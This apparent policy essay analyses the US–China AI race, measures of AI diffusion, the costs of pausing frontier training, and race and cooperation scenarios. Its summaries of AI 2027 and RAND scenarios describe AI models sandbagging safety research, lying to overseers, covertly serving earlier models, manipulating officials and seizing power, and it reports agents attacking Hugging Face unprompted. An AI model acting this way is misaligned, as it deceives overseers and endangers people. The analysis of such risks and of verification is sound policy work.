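China was almost level with the United States in innovation but about 20 places behind in diffusion. The United States also ranked 15 places lower in diffusion than in innovation, a gap less than half the size of China's. Average rankings don't show how much countries differ, so ten places might separate countries that are nearly equal or far apart.

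Ding's evidence was that Chinese businesses had been slow to take up cloud computing, digital factories, industrial robots, smart sensors and industrial software. China ranked 83rd on the International Telecommunication Union's 2017 index of access to and use of digital technology, while the United States ranked 16th. He acknowledged China's success with mobile payments and high-speed rail but considered them exceptions.

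For AI, Ding counted the universities that employed at least one researcher with a paper at a leading AI conference. China had 29 in 2020–21 and the United States had 159. American companies and universities also co-wrote more than twice as many AI papers as Chinese ones did between 2015 and 2019. These are odd measures of how well a country can spread AI, because conference papers are a sign of research strength. A technical college that trained thousands of competent AI technicians but published nothing would not count, though Ding told the commission that Washington should support community colleges. He also said it was too early to judge China's investments in AI education, which included a new university major approved in 2018.

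Based on this finding, he advised Congress to avoid exaggerating China's strength, to revive the Office of Technology Assessment, which had advised it on such questions until 1995, and to fund centres that help small businesses adopt AI.

#### Whether China has closed the gap

Ding still found a deficit in September 2024, in the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Explaining China's Diffusion Deficit* (2024). That December, on The New Bazaar podcast's *AI and the Global Battle for Tech Supremacy* (2024), he said that an essay he had co-written on the "illusion" of China's strength in AI had shown the country to be a fast follower that was not about to overtake the United States. The following March, in the Sinica Podcast's *Is China Gaining Ground in Technology Diffusion?*, the host asked him whether Chinese technology companies and their enthusiasm for open-source models were closing the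 gap. The episode's outline also lists China's success in spreading technologies that aren't general-purpose, and how Ding might change his chapter on China in a second edition. He seemed willing to revisit the details, but he has not published a new measurement that would show the gap closing.

Much of his evidence is from before ChatGPT, and at least one part of it has aged badly. Industrial robots were on his list of things Chinese businesses had been slow to adopt. By 2024, according to Gray and Gary, Chinese factories had 2,027,200 robots in operation and American ones had 393,700. China has about four times as many people, so it also led per person, by about a quarter. (Many of these robots repeat fixed movements and use no AI, so they are better evidence of China's ability to spread machinery than of its use of AI.)

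Gray and Gary, however, describe China's adoption of cloud computing as still relatively low, while Google, Microsoft and Amazon alone supply more than half the world's cloud infrastructure. A firm that already keeps its records in the cloud can connect an AI model to them more easily, so China could be ahead in factories but behind in offices, where most of today's AI is used.

A country with a poor record with earlier technologies could still do well with AI. Ding mentions that latecomers sometimes spread a new technology faster than its pioneers, because they have fewer old systems to replace. A Chinese clinic that never bought expensive records software may find it easier to adopt an AI system than an American hospital that spent years installing such software. But firms without digital records have less data for an AI system to use, so having fewer old systems could either speed up or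 slow down adoption.

### Who uses AI more

Gray and Gary warn that comparisons of AI adoption in the two countries "produce contradictory findings", depending on the survey and its criteria. They add that different measures of digital strength imply different theories of diffusion. For example, American cloud services and fast internet may give more people access to AI without ensuring that they use it well. Sorting the figures by level removes some of the contradictions, because several surveys that seem to disagree measured different levels.

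| Level | United States | China | Can they be compared? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to digital technology | 16th in the world | 83rd | Yes, but the index dates from 2017 and isn't about AI |
| People using AI, by national counts | 50% of adults outside work | More than 600 million, about 43% of everyone | Only roughly |
| People using AI, by Microsoft | 26.3% | 15.4% | In principle, if Microsoft sees Chinese apps as well as American ones |
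| Firms using AI, by government survey | 18%, then 21.7% | No figure on the same basis | No |
| Organisations using AI, by SAS | 65% | 83% | With each other, but not with the Census |
| People using AI, by McKinsey | 57% (North America) | 56% (Greater China) | With each other, but not with the Census |
| Depth of use | 0.5–3.5% of work hours in 2024 | Tokens, including video | No |
| Gain in output | 30% more software releases; 37% of firms in McKinsey's survey see an effect on earnings | No figure on the same basis | No |

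China almost certainly has more AI users than the United States. Even Microsoft's low estimate puts the number at 2.6 times the American one, and China's own count exceeds the entire US population. It is less certain that the United States leads in use per person. Microsoft finds a large American lead, while the national counts and McKinsey's survey suggest that the two countries are about level.

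Total users matter to companies that want customers and data. Gray and Gary suggest that the volume of use in China could also produce advances in narrow fields. Use per worker and depth of use matter more for productivity, and the evidence on these doesn't clearly favour either China or the United States. The only direct comparison of depth, from SAS, found a small American lead in full implementation, but it is more than two years old.

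Gray and Gary think American firms' use of Chinese models also makes it harder to say what a country's own diffusion capacity is. When Airbnb answers its customers with Alibaba's Qwen, for example, that counts as American diffusion. This seems a minor worry in a race to use AI, because in Ding's theory the country that uses a technology gets most of the benefit, whoever invented it.

A shared survey could settle much of the question of which country uses AI more. The most useful one would put the Census Bureau's question about AI use to a random sample of Chinese firms and weight the answers by employment. If the firms using AI employed well over 32% of workers, the American figure for the same months, China would be ahead in regular use. The surveyors would also have to ask what share of working hours involves AI, and for which tasks, because the productivity formula requires that information.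 Independent researchers would need to run the survey, since Chinese officials have a target of 70% penetration by 2027 and American AI companies want to impress investors.

Evidence on output would take longer, because economists would have to check over several years, in both countries, whether output per hour had grown faster in industries where AI use had risen a lot than in other industries. Gains in American software and finance but not in Chinese factories, or the other way round, would show which country was getting more from AI. For now, a government that says its country leads the world in using AI is basing that claim on one level out of four.

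## What a pause costs under each view of the race

In September 2026, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that the whole industry should improve its models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. He wrote that AI had begun to speed up AI research and that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face without anyone asking them to. He feared that within six to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents with the same faults could hijack computers across the entire internet.

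In a passage that Qian quotes, he also wrote that American companies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China, because after that Chinese projects that hadn't slowed down would pull ahead.

This limit is hard to reconcile with his view of how much time safety needs. He thought an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. But Chinese models have trailed by about seven months on average, and Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Amodei himself says the American lead is rarely more than six to 12 months. If American companies slowed down alone, they could gain at most one year, and they would use up their whole lead.

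### How large a lead would be enough

One proposal is to get further ahead before slowing down. Amodei wants tighter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment and measures against unauthorised distillation, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. Several people in Washington told Qian that a larger lead would make the United States more comfortable with slowing down. When she asked how large a lead would be enough, nobody had a clear answer. She infers from American policy that the unspoken answer is "the larger, the better".

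Qian blames a habit of bundling six supposed Chinese advantages into the comparison. Talent, electricity and data help make models, while commercial success, open-weight models and diffusion concern what happens to models afterwards. She asks whether each of the first three could change who leads at the frontier during a slowdown, and answers "not much" each time.

On talent, she cites research that followed 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers at American institutions in 2019 and found that 87 were still at American institutions in 2025. Chinese laboratories pay about an eighth as much as American ones, and at the end of 2025 DeepSeek had a twentieth of Anthropic's staff. On electricity, she replies that China lacks the chips to use its surplus. On data, she notes that only about 1.1% of web content is in Chinese and that platforms such as WeChat keep outsiders from collecting their data, so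 both countries train their models on much the same, mostly Western, internet.

These answers are convincing for a slowdown of a few months but would be weaker for one lasting several years, because China could train more researchers and make more chips in that time.

The other three advantages work differently, because China can lead in them without its models getting closer to the frontier. Qian describes the usual argument as a fear that the United States is good at the frontier while China is good at something else, so a slowdown would take away America's only edge. But if the benefits of the frontier and of use simply add up, losing the frontier lead does the United States the same harm whether or not China is ahead in use. China's lead in use makes the loss worse only if what matters is which country has the larger total.

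Qian concludes that the obstacle to slowing down is more psychological than technical, which may be true of many officials. But her question can be answered once someone specifies how much being first is worth.

### A worked example

A pause pays off if the harm it averts is greater than what it costs:

harm averted > W × [p(d) − p(0)] + G × k(d)

Here d is the length of the pause in months, W is the value of being first, and p(d) is the chance that the rival overtakes during the pause. G is the gain from using AI, and k(d) is the share of that gain the country loses by pausing. The values below are invented to show how the formula works.

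Suppose the best estimate of the lead is 4 months, with a standard deviation of 3 months on a bell curve. The rival overtakes if the lead is shorter than the pause. The chance of this is 9% with no pause, because the rival might already be ahead in secret. It is 37% with a three-month pause and 75% with a six-month one.

Now suppose a six-month training pause averts harm worth 20 and doesn't reduce the use of AI, so k is zero. If being first is worth 100, the loss from pausing is 100 × (0.75 − 0.09), or about 66, which is more than the harm averted. If being first is worth 10, the loss is only 6.6. With these numbers, the pause is worthwhile as long as being first is worth less than about 30, so the two sides could agree on every fact about Chinese models and about the danger and still disagree about the pause.

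The formula also answers Qian's question. If being first is worth 100, the six-month pause becomes worthwhile when the expected lead reaches about eight and a half months. The required lead rises to just under ten months if being first is worth 200, and to about 12 months if it is worth 1,000. So a lead can be large enough to make the pause worthwhile, and the required lead grows slowly as the prize grows.

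Uncertainty matters about as much as the prize. If the prize stays at 100 but the standard deviation doubles to 6 months, the required lead rises from eight and a half months to about ten. Better information about Chinese laboratories is therefore worth about as much as an extra month and a half of lead. (On a bell curve big surprises are very rare, so someone who seriously fears a secret Chinese breakthrough should want a larger lead than these figures suggest.)

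Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, argues that Amodei asserts the value of being first more than he demonstrates it. Bauschard agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but he asks which capabilities the lead has to be in, how long it has to last, and how a slightly better model would produce military domination. These are all questions about W in the formula, and the pause depends on W more than on anything else.

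#### Pausing release instead

A deployment pause delays the use of AI but does not slow the race for the frontier. If the gain from using AI over the next five years arrives evenly, a six-month pause loses a tenth of it. Suppose one person values being first at 100 and five years of use at 10, while another values being first at 10 and use at 100. The first person would lose 1 from the pause, and the second would lose 10.

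| Six-month pause by one country alone | Cost if the frontier is the prize | Cost if use is the prize |
|---|---|---|
| Training pause | 66 | 6.6 |
| Deployment pause | 1 | 10 |

The first person would lose a lot from the training pause and little from the deployment pause, and the reverse is true for the second person. The largest loss from a deployment pause is still far smaller than the largest loss from a training pause, because a country that uses AI late loses only the months it missed. It could lose more if use keeps growing. For example, if use starts from nothing and rises steadily for five years, a six-month delay loses 19% of the gain, because the months cut off at the end are the most valuable. The second person would then lose 19, almost as much as the 20 lost from the training pause.

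The two kinds of pause also prevent different harms. Holding back a new model stops criminals from using it to hack or commit fraud, but it wouldn't have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, which happened during a test.

### How much delay a slowdown buys

Amodei returned to the subject in November. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reported that Anthropic had delayed its own training. According to Freedom Bunker, the company moved the start of pre-training for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to improve the model's security and alignment (how well it does what people intend). Pre-training is the first stage of making a model, in which it learns from huge amounts of data. Anthropic also stopped the general release of new frontier models until it gets better at spotting misuse.

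Amodei called the six weeks "very substantial". Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimated that they would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks his model slightly understates the effect. Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, which wants a much longer slowdown. His estimate is much shorter than six weeks mainly because Anthropic's other research continues. Qian cites an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that pre-training would use only 7% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined compute by late 2026, down from 67% in early 2024. Much of the progress now comes from later stages of training, which a delay to pre-training doesn't stop.

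The d in the formula should therefore be the delay to capability, not calendar time. With the earlier numbers and a prize of 100, delaying capability by six weeks means a loss of 11 points, while a three-day delay means a loss of about half a point. If Lifland is right, Anthropic gave up very little of its lead by slowing down, but it also gained very little safety. The company may still have benefited from the weeks it spent on security.

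In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei also proposed a different kind of delay, a legally required waiting period, perhaps of 60 to 90 days at first, during which companies could not use a significantly more capable model to improve future frontier models. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version that exempts safety research. Lifland prefers this kind of delay. He estimates that 60 to 90 days would delay full automation of AI research by about two months, and 14 days by about two weeks. These are middle estimates from very wide ranges.

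A waiting period suits people who think the race is for widespread use, because customers could in principle use the new model while the company's own researchers waited. The loss from a two-month delay would be 16 if being first is worth 100, but only 1.6 if it is worth 10. The wait would still set back use eventually. Lifland expects the 60-to-90-day rule to delay AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months.

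### Slowing down with more chips

If the race is for computing power, a training pause may barely set a country back. Parrack (2026) argues in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that America's real advantage over China is its nine-to-one lead in compute, which he thinks is worth years, rather than its lead of a few months in research. He defines pacing as running research below full speed while still deploying AI.

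Parrack estimates that a leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese counterpart, which makes its research about 1.9 times as fast when their models are equally capable. It could therefore match the Chinese laboratory's pace with a fraction of its chips and use the rest for safety work or customers. Suppose the United States as a whole has nine times China's compute. If China put half its compute into research and the United States matched that amount, the United States would have 17 times as much compute left to run AI for other work.

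The measured lead weakens the first half of this argument. Chinese laboratories have fewer chips, but their models have stayed about seven months behind American ones since 2023, partly through copying. If an American laboratory slowed its research to the pace a Chinese rival could reach without copying, its lead would shrink for as long as the rival had something to copy.

But a pause by the leader also leaves less to copy. If half of China's progress comes from copying and stops when American laboratories stop, a six-month pause uses up only three months of the lead, and its cost in the worked example falls from 66 to 28. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes that he thinks the American lead is larger than Amodei allows, especially if the worry is that China would push the frontier forward by itself. Matching a model is easier than overtaking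 it, and this difference is not included in the worked example.

Parrack also considers whether China could pool its compute while the United States can't. By his figures, if four Chinese laboratories each had as much compute as the one in his comparison, together they would have more than any single American laboratory. American companies might struggle to pool theirs. Amodei thinks they would need an exemption from competition law even to discuss limits on their pace, according to Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026).

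Parrack's simpler reason for thinking that pacing loses little time is that haste causes delays. OpenAI has lost weeks or months to failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release, and it has warned more than 100 organisations about its agents' misbehaviour. A company that avoided such accidents might progress just as fast overall. This is only one company's bad year, but it is direct evidence that racing does not always speed up progress.

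Halting chip purchases would be a far greater setback for someone who wants the largest stock of compute. If the world's stock kept growing at its current rate, six months without buying would cut the American share from 72% to about 40%.

### Pausing together

If China pauses too, it does not reduce the lead, so the first term of the formula is zero. The only loss to the United States is then any AI use it gives up. The pause would also avert more harm, because a careless Chinese laboratory could lose control of its AI just as an American one could.

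Amodei's plan has three steps. AI companies would first let independent evaluators work inside them, which Anthropic has begun to do. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common standards and limits on their pace. Finally, democratic governments would seek agreement with authoritarian ones. Infobae reports that he even suggested a joint speed limit on recursive self-improvement, which he compared to the SALT treaties that limited American and Soviet missiles. He thought such a limit was barely possible.

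Lifland thinks Amodei relies too little on the last step. He thinks making the risks very small would take many years of slowdown, and no country has a lead that long. He wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then to negotiate. If the talks failed and China seemed set on racing, he would restart research but go as slowly as possible without losing. Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", because he believes that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first and that people can build it safely. Mowshowitz complains that Amodei does not answer the most useful question, which is whether he would want a full pause if everyone joined it.

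China might also cheat. If the United States pauses training for six months and there is a chance q that China secretly keeps training, the expected loss is 66 × q. The pause averts 20 of harm, so it is worthwhile if q is below about 30%. If inspectors would catch any cheating after two months, and the United States would then resume training, the loss from cheating would be 16 and the shorter pause would still avert about 7 of harm. The pause would then be worthwhile if q were below about two-thirds. Inspection is valuable even if it deters nobody, because it limits how long a cheat can gain.

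Someone who thinks the race is for widespread use has little reason to worry about cheating on a training pause, since a country that pauses alone loses only 6.6. By the same logic, Beijing should lose little from such a pause, because its dated targets are for use. But freezing both countries where they stood would also keep Chinese models behind American ones, and Beijing may suspect that this is the purpose. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the Global Times called Amodei's proposal an attempt to "uphold Washington's monopolistic hegemony" in advanced technology. Amodei makes that suspicion more plausible by wanting to cooperate with China on safety while continuing to tighten chip controls. Widening the lead would make it safer for America to pause alone but would probably make a joint pause harder to agree on.

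### Where the two prizes can't be separated

The worked example assumes that a training pause doesn't slow the use of AI. That is probably wrong, because better models can increase use, as GPT-5 did. In the formula, k would then be above zero for a training pause. For someone who values use at 100 and being first at 10, the six-month training pause is still worthwhile if it loses less than about 13% of the gain from use. A deployment pause loses 10% to 19%, so whether the training pause is worthwhile depends on how much of the gain comes from models that don't exist yet.

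In the short run, most growth in the use of AI probably doesn't depend on better models, since many of the obstacles Narayanan and Kapoor describe lie outside the models. A training pause could even increase use for a while by freeing chips. SemiAnalysis expected pre-training and the later stages of training together to take up 62% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's compute by late 2026. The two companies could serve far more people if they stopped all training and customers wanted the extra capacity. Going without better models would matter more in a pause of several years, especially if agents will do the work of fitting AI into each firm.

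#### Haste in a share contest

Countries competing over use can have reason to cut corners, and a simple game shows when. Two countries compete for a prize worth 100, and each can be careful or hasty. If both make the same choice, each has an even chance of winning. A hasty country beats a careful one 80% of the time. Each hasty country adds a 10% chance of a disaster that leaves both with nothing.

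If second place is worth nothing, two careful countries each have an expected payoff of 50. If only one is hasty, it can expect 72 and its careful rival 18. If both are hasty, each can expect 40. Each country does better by being hasty whatever the other does, so both choose haste and end up worse off than if they had both been careful.

But if second place is worth more than about 69, being careful is the better choice whatever the other side does. A contest for share of AI use is like this, since the country that comes second still gains a great deal. So countries competing over use have little reason to risk a disaster that would ruin them both.

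They still have a reason to risk smaller harms that fall partly on each other. Suppose releasing a model early gains a country 5 and causes harm worth 8, such as fraud or hacking, with half of it in the other country. The country that releases early gains 1 overall and the other loses 4. If both release early, each loses 3. The pressure to release early is greater when they compete for foreign users, because an early release can win users who then stay.

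### The race as an argument against rules

American companies have long used the fear of losing to China to argue against regulation. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces this back to 2018, when Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, told the Senate that limits on technologies such as facial recognition would make America fall behind Chinese competitors. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI rules, after supporters warned that the United States would otherwise lose the race to China. The ban never became law.

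Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, calls this reasoning the "Regulation Sacrifice", the view that each month of extra speed does more for national security than any reduction in risk that oversight could bring. He accepts the aim of national security and asks whether dropping the rules would serve it. The case for dropping them depends on three beliefs: that the extra speed brings a lasting lead, that rules slow innovation a lot, and that racing without safeguards makes a country safer.

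Abiri rejects the first because AI spreads so quickly. He cites a fall in the performance gap between American and Chinese systems from 9% to 2% in 13 months. This is weak evidence because the gap is in scores, not months. In the formula, a short lead makes being first worth less, as Abiri says, but it also lets the rival overtake sooner during a pause, as Amodei fears. Abiri's argument holds only if the first effect is larger, which depends on whether anything decisive can happen in a few months.

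On the second belief, Abiri relies mostly on research into environmental rules, which has generally found that they have small effects on competitiveness. AI companies may be different, but Parrack's examples from OpenAI support the same conclusion. On the third belief, Abiri argues that rivals and terrorists would get the same dangerous capabilities, so a country that removed its safeguards would also remove its protection. This argument is strongest for hacking and biological weapons, where one careless release can harm everyone.

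Another flaw in the argument against rules is that not every rule is a training pause. Amodei wants companies to assess the risks of new models, let outsiders test them and disclose serious incidents. A company can disclose an incident without delaying a training run, so that rule barely slows the race, whether it is for frontier models, computing power or widespread use. The ban on state rules would have blocked many such rules along with any that did slow frontier development.

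## How race and cooperation scenarios end when use is the prize

Arguments about slowing down usually rest on a story about how the race would end, and any such story has to specify what the winner gets. The best-known one is *AI 2027*, which Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues published in April 2025. *AI 2027* follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent, month by month until the story splits into a "race" ending and a "slowdown" ending. Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote the race ending first because it seemed the most plausible to them, then looked for the most likely way humans could stay in control from the same starting point. They call the endings forecasts, not recommendations, and have since stressed that 2027 was only the single most likely year.

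### Two months in *AI 2027*

DeepCent is about six months behind OpenBrain in the middle of 2026. Chinese spies then steal the parameters of OpenBrain's best model, and by August 2027 the gap is two months. DeepCent still has a tenth of the world's compute, half as much as OpenBrain. Its AI makes research 10 times as fast, and OpenBrain's makes it 25 times as fast. At OpenBrain's speed, two months of research brings about as much progress in methods as four years without AI.

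In September, researchers find signs that OpenBrain's newest model, Agent-4, is working against them. When they add random noise to copies of it, the copies do better on some safety research, as if Agent-4 had been holding back on purpose. The safety team wants to go back to an older model. The company's leaders are interested, but the evidence is circumstantial, and a pause could give China the lead. A committee of company managers and government officials decides the matter by six votes to four.

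In the race ending, the six vote to carry on. Agent-4 designs its successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4 rather than OpenBrain. By November DeepCent is three months behind. China's leader fears that America will use its AI to overthrow him, and his experts have made him afraid of AI that turns on its makers, so he offers unprecedented concessions in return for a treaty to pause. The American president refuses because his side is winning, although the Americans had earlier felt that a two-month lead was too short to stop safely. Qian's contacts in Washington couldn't say how large a lead would be enough for a slowdown, and in this story neither lead is enough.

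Wide use comes late, as a result of the race. OpenBrain keeps its best models for its own research in the first half of 2027, then releases a cheaper version of one in July, after trailing American companies release their own models. Once Agent-5 seems likely to bring victory, officials and commanders get access to it, and later the public does too. Agent-5 convinces the generals that China is building terrifying weapons with AI, and Chinese AI systems make the same argument about the United States in Beijing. Both countries set up special economic zones where AI runs the factories, and by the end of 2028 these make a million robots a month. In 2029 the two AIs negotiate a peace treaty that secretly serves only themselves. According to the summary of *AI 2027*, once the AI has enough robots, it releases a biological weapon that kills everyone.

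The disaster in this ending requires both a dangerous model and widespread use. Kokotajlo and colleagues write that Agent-5 could plausibly attempt a coup in December 2027 but doesn't, because people could probably still switch it off. It waits until people have built it an army and an industry. A government that had the same model but kept it away from weapons and factories would probably be in less danger, though Agent-5 is persuasive enough that it might talk people into lifting those restrictions. The government would also have to believe that its rival was being equally careful.

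In the slowdown ending, the six vote to stop and check. OpenBrain locks the shared memory through which copies of Agent-4 communicate, questions them separately and catches them in contradictory lies. It then switches Agent-4 off and trains a replacement that reasons in readable English. The replacement makes research 20 times as fast, compared with 70 times for Agent-4, and by December DeepCent has caught up. But the president has used an emergency law to shut down the AGI projects of five trailing American companies and sell most of their chips to OpenBrain. OpenBrain now has half the world's compute, five times as much as DeepCent, and by February 2028 it is ahead again.

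This happier ending depends on compute being worth more than a lead of a few months, as Parrack argues, but it doesn't come from cooperation. Diplomats discuss a treaty in December 2027 and achieve nothing, because neither government wants to appear to give in. The president then turns down a compromise and tries to build an advantage large enough to defeat China. DeepCent suspects that its model is as untrustworthy as Agent-4, but it can't slow down without falling further behind, so Beijing settles on an unproven fix, which fails.

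Peace comes only when the Chinese AI secretly betrays its own side in July 2028. A bloodless coup overthrows the Chinese government around 2030. The United States wins, or more exactly, the 10 to 20 executives and officials on the committee that controls its AI do. Kokotajlo and colleagues think the committee could plausibly either give up this power or keep it.

### Where use decides the outcome in RAND's scenarios

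Researchers have paid comparatively little rigorous attention to how AGI would affect competition between the United States and China, according to CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026). In the RAND report *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* (2025), Pavel, Ke and colleagues used existing literature and 26 interviews to write eight short scenarios, which they chose for their possible impact rather than their likelihood. They sorted the scenarios by whether one actor or several develop AGI, and by whether the United States, its adversaries or neither ends up stronger. In two of the scenarios, AGI development stops.

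All eight scenarios assume that AGI is possible and transformative, so they take a threshold for granted. But in several, the winner is whoever uses AGI best.

| RAND scenario | What decides who gains |
|---|---|
| The New '90s | Rivals build AGI over a year after the United States and are years behind in applying it |
| Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads | Several countries, including China, build AGI, but America and its allies adopt it faster and restrict chips |
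| Cold War 2 | America and China build roughly equal AGI and try to lock other countries into using theirs |
| Authoritarian Advantage | China leads in commercial use and in fitting AGI into society |
| The Wild Frontier | AGI is cheap and spreads to everyone, and states lose power to companies and criminals |
| The Corked Bottle | An accident leads to a treaty, which both countries partly evade |

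(In the other two, an AGI coup weakens both countries, and a war halts development.)

*Authoritarian Advantage* is the clearest example of a scenario in which use is the prize. China sells surveillance technology and shares compute across Latin America, Africa and the Middle East, while unemployment and disinformation weaken the United States. The scenario depends on the assumption, which Ding doesn't make, that AGI suits authoritarian governments because central control lets them deploy it fast and contain the side effects. Someone who doubts this could still accept that leading in use matters, but expect a different country to lead.

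The two scenarios in which America wins differ on whether AI should be widely used. In *The New '90s*, AI is much better at finding weaknesses in software than at fixing them, so Washington takes direct control and decides against spreading AGI widely. In the coalition scenario, defence keeps pace with attack, and wide deployment helps society protect itself. Whether a country should want to be first to put powerful AI into every office therefore depends partly on whether AI will help attackers more than defenders, which nobody yet knows. Pavel and colleagues also say it is unclear whether a technical lead brings a geopolitical advantage at all, since a fast follower might get most of the benefits.

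### What the fast and slow camps both accept

In Narayanan and Kapoor's slower scenario, AI is a normal technology that spreads over decades, and no single month is decisive. In late 2025, they and three of the people behind *AI 2027* listed the views they shared in Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. Nicholas Carlini brought the two sides together and wrote the first draft.

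They agree that AI will be a normal technology until "strong AGI" arrives, meaning systems that do virtually everything humans can do just as well, but faster and cheaper. Until then, firms will hand over tasks gradually as they come to trust AI. They also agree that if companies built and deployed strong AGI within the next decade, the result would not be normal.

Both sides expected the world in early 2029 to look basically as it did in 2025. None of them would be very surprised if, at the end of 2029, AI still couldn't reliably book a flight to Paris on an ordinary website. The *AI 2027* side agreed "only barely", because its three members' median dates for strong AGI were 2030, 2033 and 2035. They wrote before the 2026 jumps in AI's hacking ability, so their dates may have changed since.

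Their main remaining disagreement affects which prize matters. Narayanan and Kapoor don't think a company can develop strong AGI in a laboratory, because the AI would have to learn from the real world, which limits how fast it can learn. The other side expects progress to speed up dramatically when AI automates AI research. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, the country that uses AI most widely may also have the best material for improving it, so the race for use could decide the race for the frontier. The USCC makes a version of this argument when it says that Chinese factories produce data for better models.

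Both sides of the joint article also think that current AI should not have autonomous control of nuclear weapons, data centres, technology companies or government decisions, which would rule out most of the powers that officials give Agent-5. They want independent audits and protection for whistleblowers. They think it is generally good for AI to spread through the economy, partly because people then learn its weaknesses, but that a secret intelligence explosion would be dangerous. The *AI 2027* side leaves open that people might hand over important decisions later, after rigorous proof that the AI is safe.

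### Four endings

A race for use, like a race for the frontier, can end in rivalry or cooperation. The stories below are invented, but most of their parts come from published scenarios or events in 2026.

#### Racing to the frontier

In 2028 an American company has a model that does most of its research, and Chinese companies are seven months behind. The company's testers find that the model hides information from them. Fixing the problem properly would take three months and cut the lead to four, and nobody can promise Washington that four months would be enough. So the company patches the model and carries on. It doesn't release the model, because Chinese companies would train on its outputs. With less to copy, the Chinese companies fall further behind and skip their own safety tests to save time.

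Nobody gains unless the patch works, in which case the United States gets an advantage that could last, controlled by a small group of people. Beijing may act before it knows whether the patch works. In *AI 2027*, Chinese leaders consider going to war if they can't get a mutual slowdown, and Kokotajlo and colleagues expect a race to superintelligence to end in war, a deal or effective surrender.

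An agreement to prevent this would have to cover model development: large training runs, the use of AI to do AI research, and models that companies use only internally. Customers could keep using the AI they already have.

#### Cooperating at the frontier

In one scenario, an AI system damages a power grid badly enough to frighten both governments. They sign a treaty to build more capable AI slowly, under inspection, and keep using existing models. In July 2026, Axios' *First look* (2026) described a plan of this kind for the United States and China to agree on a "verified slowdown". Larsen, another of the people behind *AI 2027*, told Axios that development should take many years, "maybe a decade or so", instead of a single year.

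Both countries gain time to make AI safe. The United States also keeps its lead, which gives China a reason to ask for something in return, such as chips. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), a RAND paper on the game theory of the race, finds that shared risks such as misuse and loss of control could create the conditions for such a deal.

What goes wrong is cheating. Kokotajlo and colleagues discuss four ways to detect it:

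- spies and satellites, which a well-hidden project could evade;
- inspectors who check that the chips are switched off, which is reliable but extremely expensive;
- devices on each chip that report what it is computing, in boxes that show any tampering;
- AI lie detectors for officials, which don't work yet and which politicians would resist.

They accept that each side would probably hide some chips, but estimate that a cluster with 5% of the earlier compute would do research only about 5% as fast. At that rate, a country seven months behind would need almost 12 years to catch up with a rival that had really stopped. Parrack's figures are less reassuring. If 3.5 times the compute makes research 1.9 times as fast, then roughly

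speed = (share of compute)^0.51

and a cluster with 5% of the compute would run at about a fifth of full speed. The cheat would catch up in under three years. That stretches Parrack's estimate a long way, but it suggests that a treaty lasting a decade would need inspectors who can find quite small clusters.

#### Racing for use

Beijing's deadline for 70% penetration arrives in 2027, and provincial officials compete to report high figures. Hospitals, factories and town halls install agents quickly. American politicians respond to the figures by offering subsidies to firms that do the same. Most of the agents work, and both economies grow faster, mostly through many small gains. According to Minval, an Azerbaijani news site that summarised a Foreign Policy article on China's strategy, a company in Guangdong used data from smart cameras to train a quality-control model and now saves more than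 $140,000 a year.

Then criminals find a flaw in a popular agent platform. Suppose 10,000 firms run agents. If 1% of the firms install them carelessly, criminals can get into 100 firms, but a flaw in a platform they all use lets criminals into all 10,000. Officials had counted the agents but not how many of them were secure. Chinese planners do count this way. Minval reports a target of 1,000 industrial agents, 500 uses for them and 1,000 model enterprises by 2027.

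Competition also pushes people out of decisions. Suppose an agent prepares a customs clearance in one minute and an official takes nine minutes to check it. A port that drops the check clears goods ten times as fast, and its rivals lose business until they drop it too. This can happen even if nobody thinks the race has a finish line. In *AI 2027*, officials who refuse to use Agent-5 lose out to those who use it, and in RAND's *Wild Frontier*, people give tasks to AGI that are too complicated for humans to check.

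Other countries get cheap AI, but they depend on whoever supplies it. Minval reports that in June 2026 Anthropic suspended worldwide access to its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models to comply with sudden American export restrictions. A hospital abroad that had built its work around one of those models would have lost access to it.

Open-weight models solve that problem, but developers can remove their safeguards. In August 2026 Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, held back the parameters of GLM-5.3 for two weeks because it was worried about the model's hacking ability, then published them. Developers downloaded the model more than 1.4 million times from Hugging Face and released about 80 modified versions in little over a month. Most only made it faster or able to run on weaker machines. But within days of the model's release, one developer had published a version without the built-in safeguards and described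 it as a tool for security research.

Z.ai can't recall any of these copies. In 2026 members of Congress proposed two laws, the AI Kill Switch Act and the AI Emergency Button Act, that would require developers to provide a way to switch off their models. That can work for a model on the developer's own servers, but not for a copy on someone else's. American companies such as Meta and Nvidia have the same problem, since they also publish open-weight models.

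A buyer therefore has to choose between a model that a foreign government can have switched off and one that nobody can switch off. Reducing either danger tends to increase the other. Open-weight models lag the best models at hacking, which limits the harm. The lag gives defenders a few months to find and fix the weaknesses that an open model will later expose, provided they have access to the better model and someone installs the fixes.

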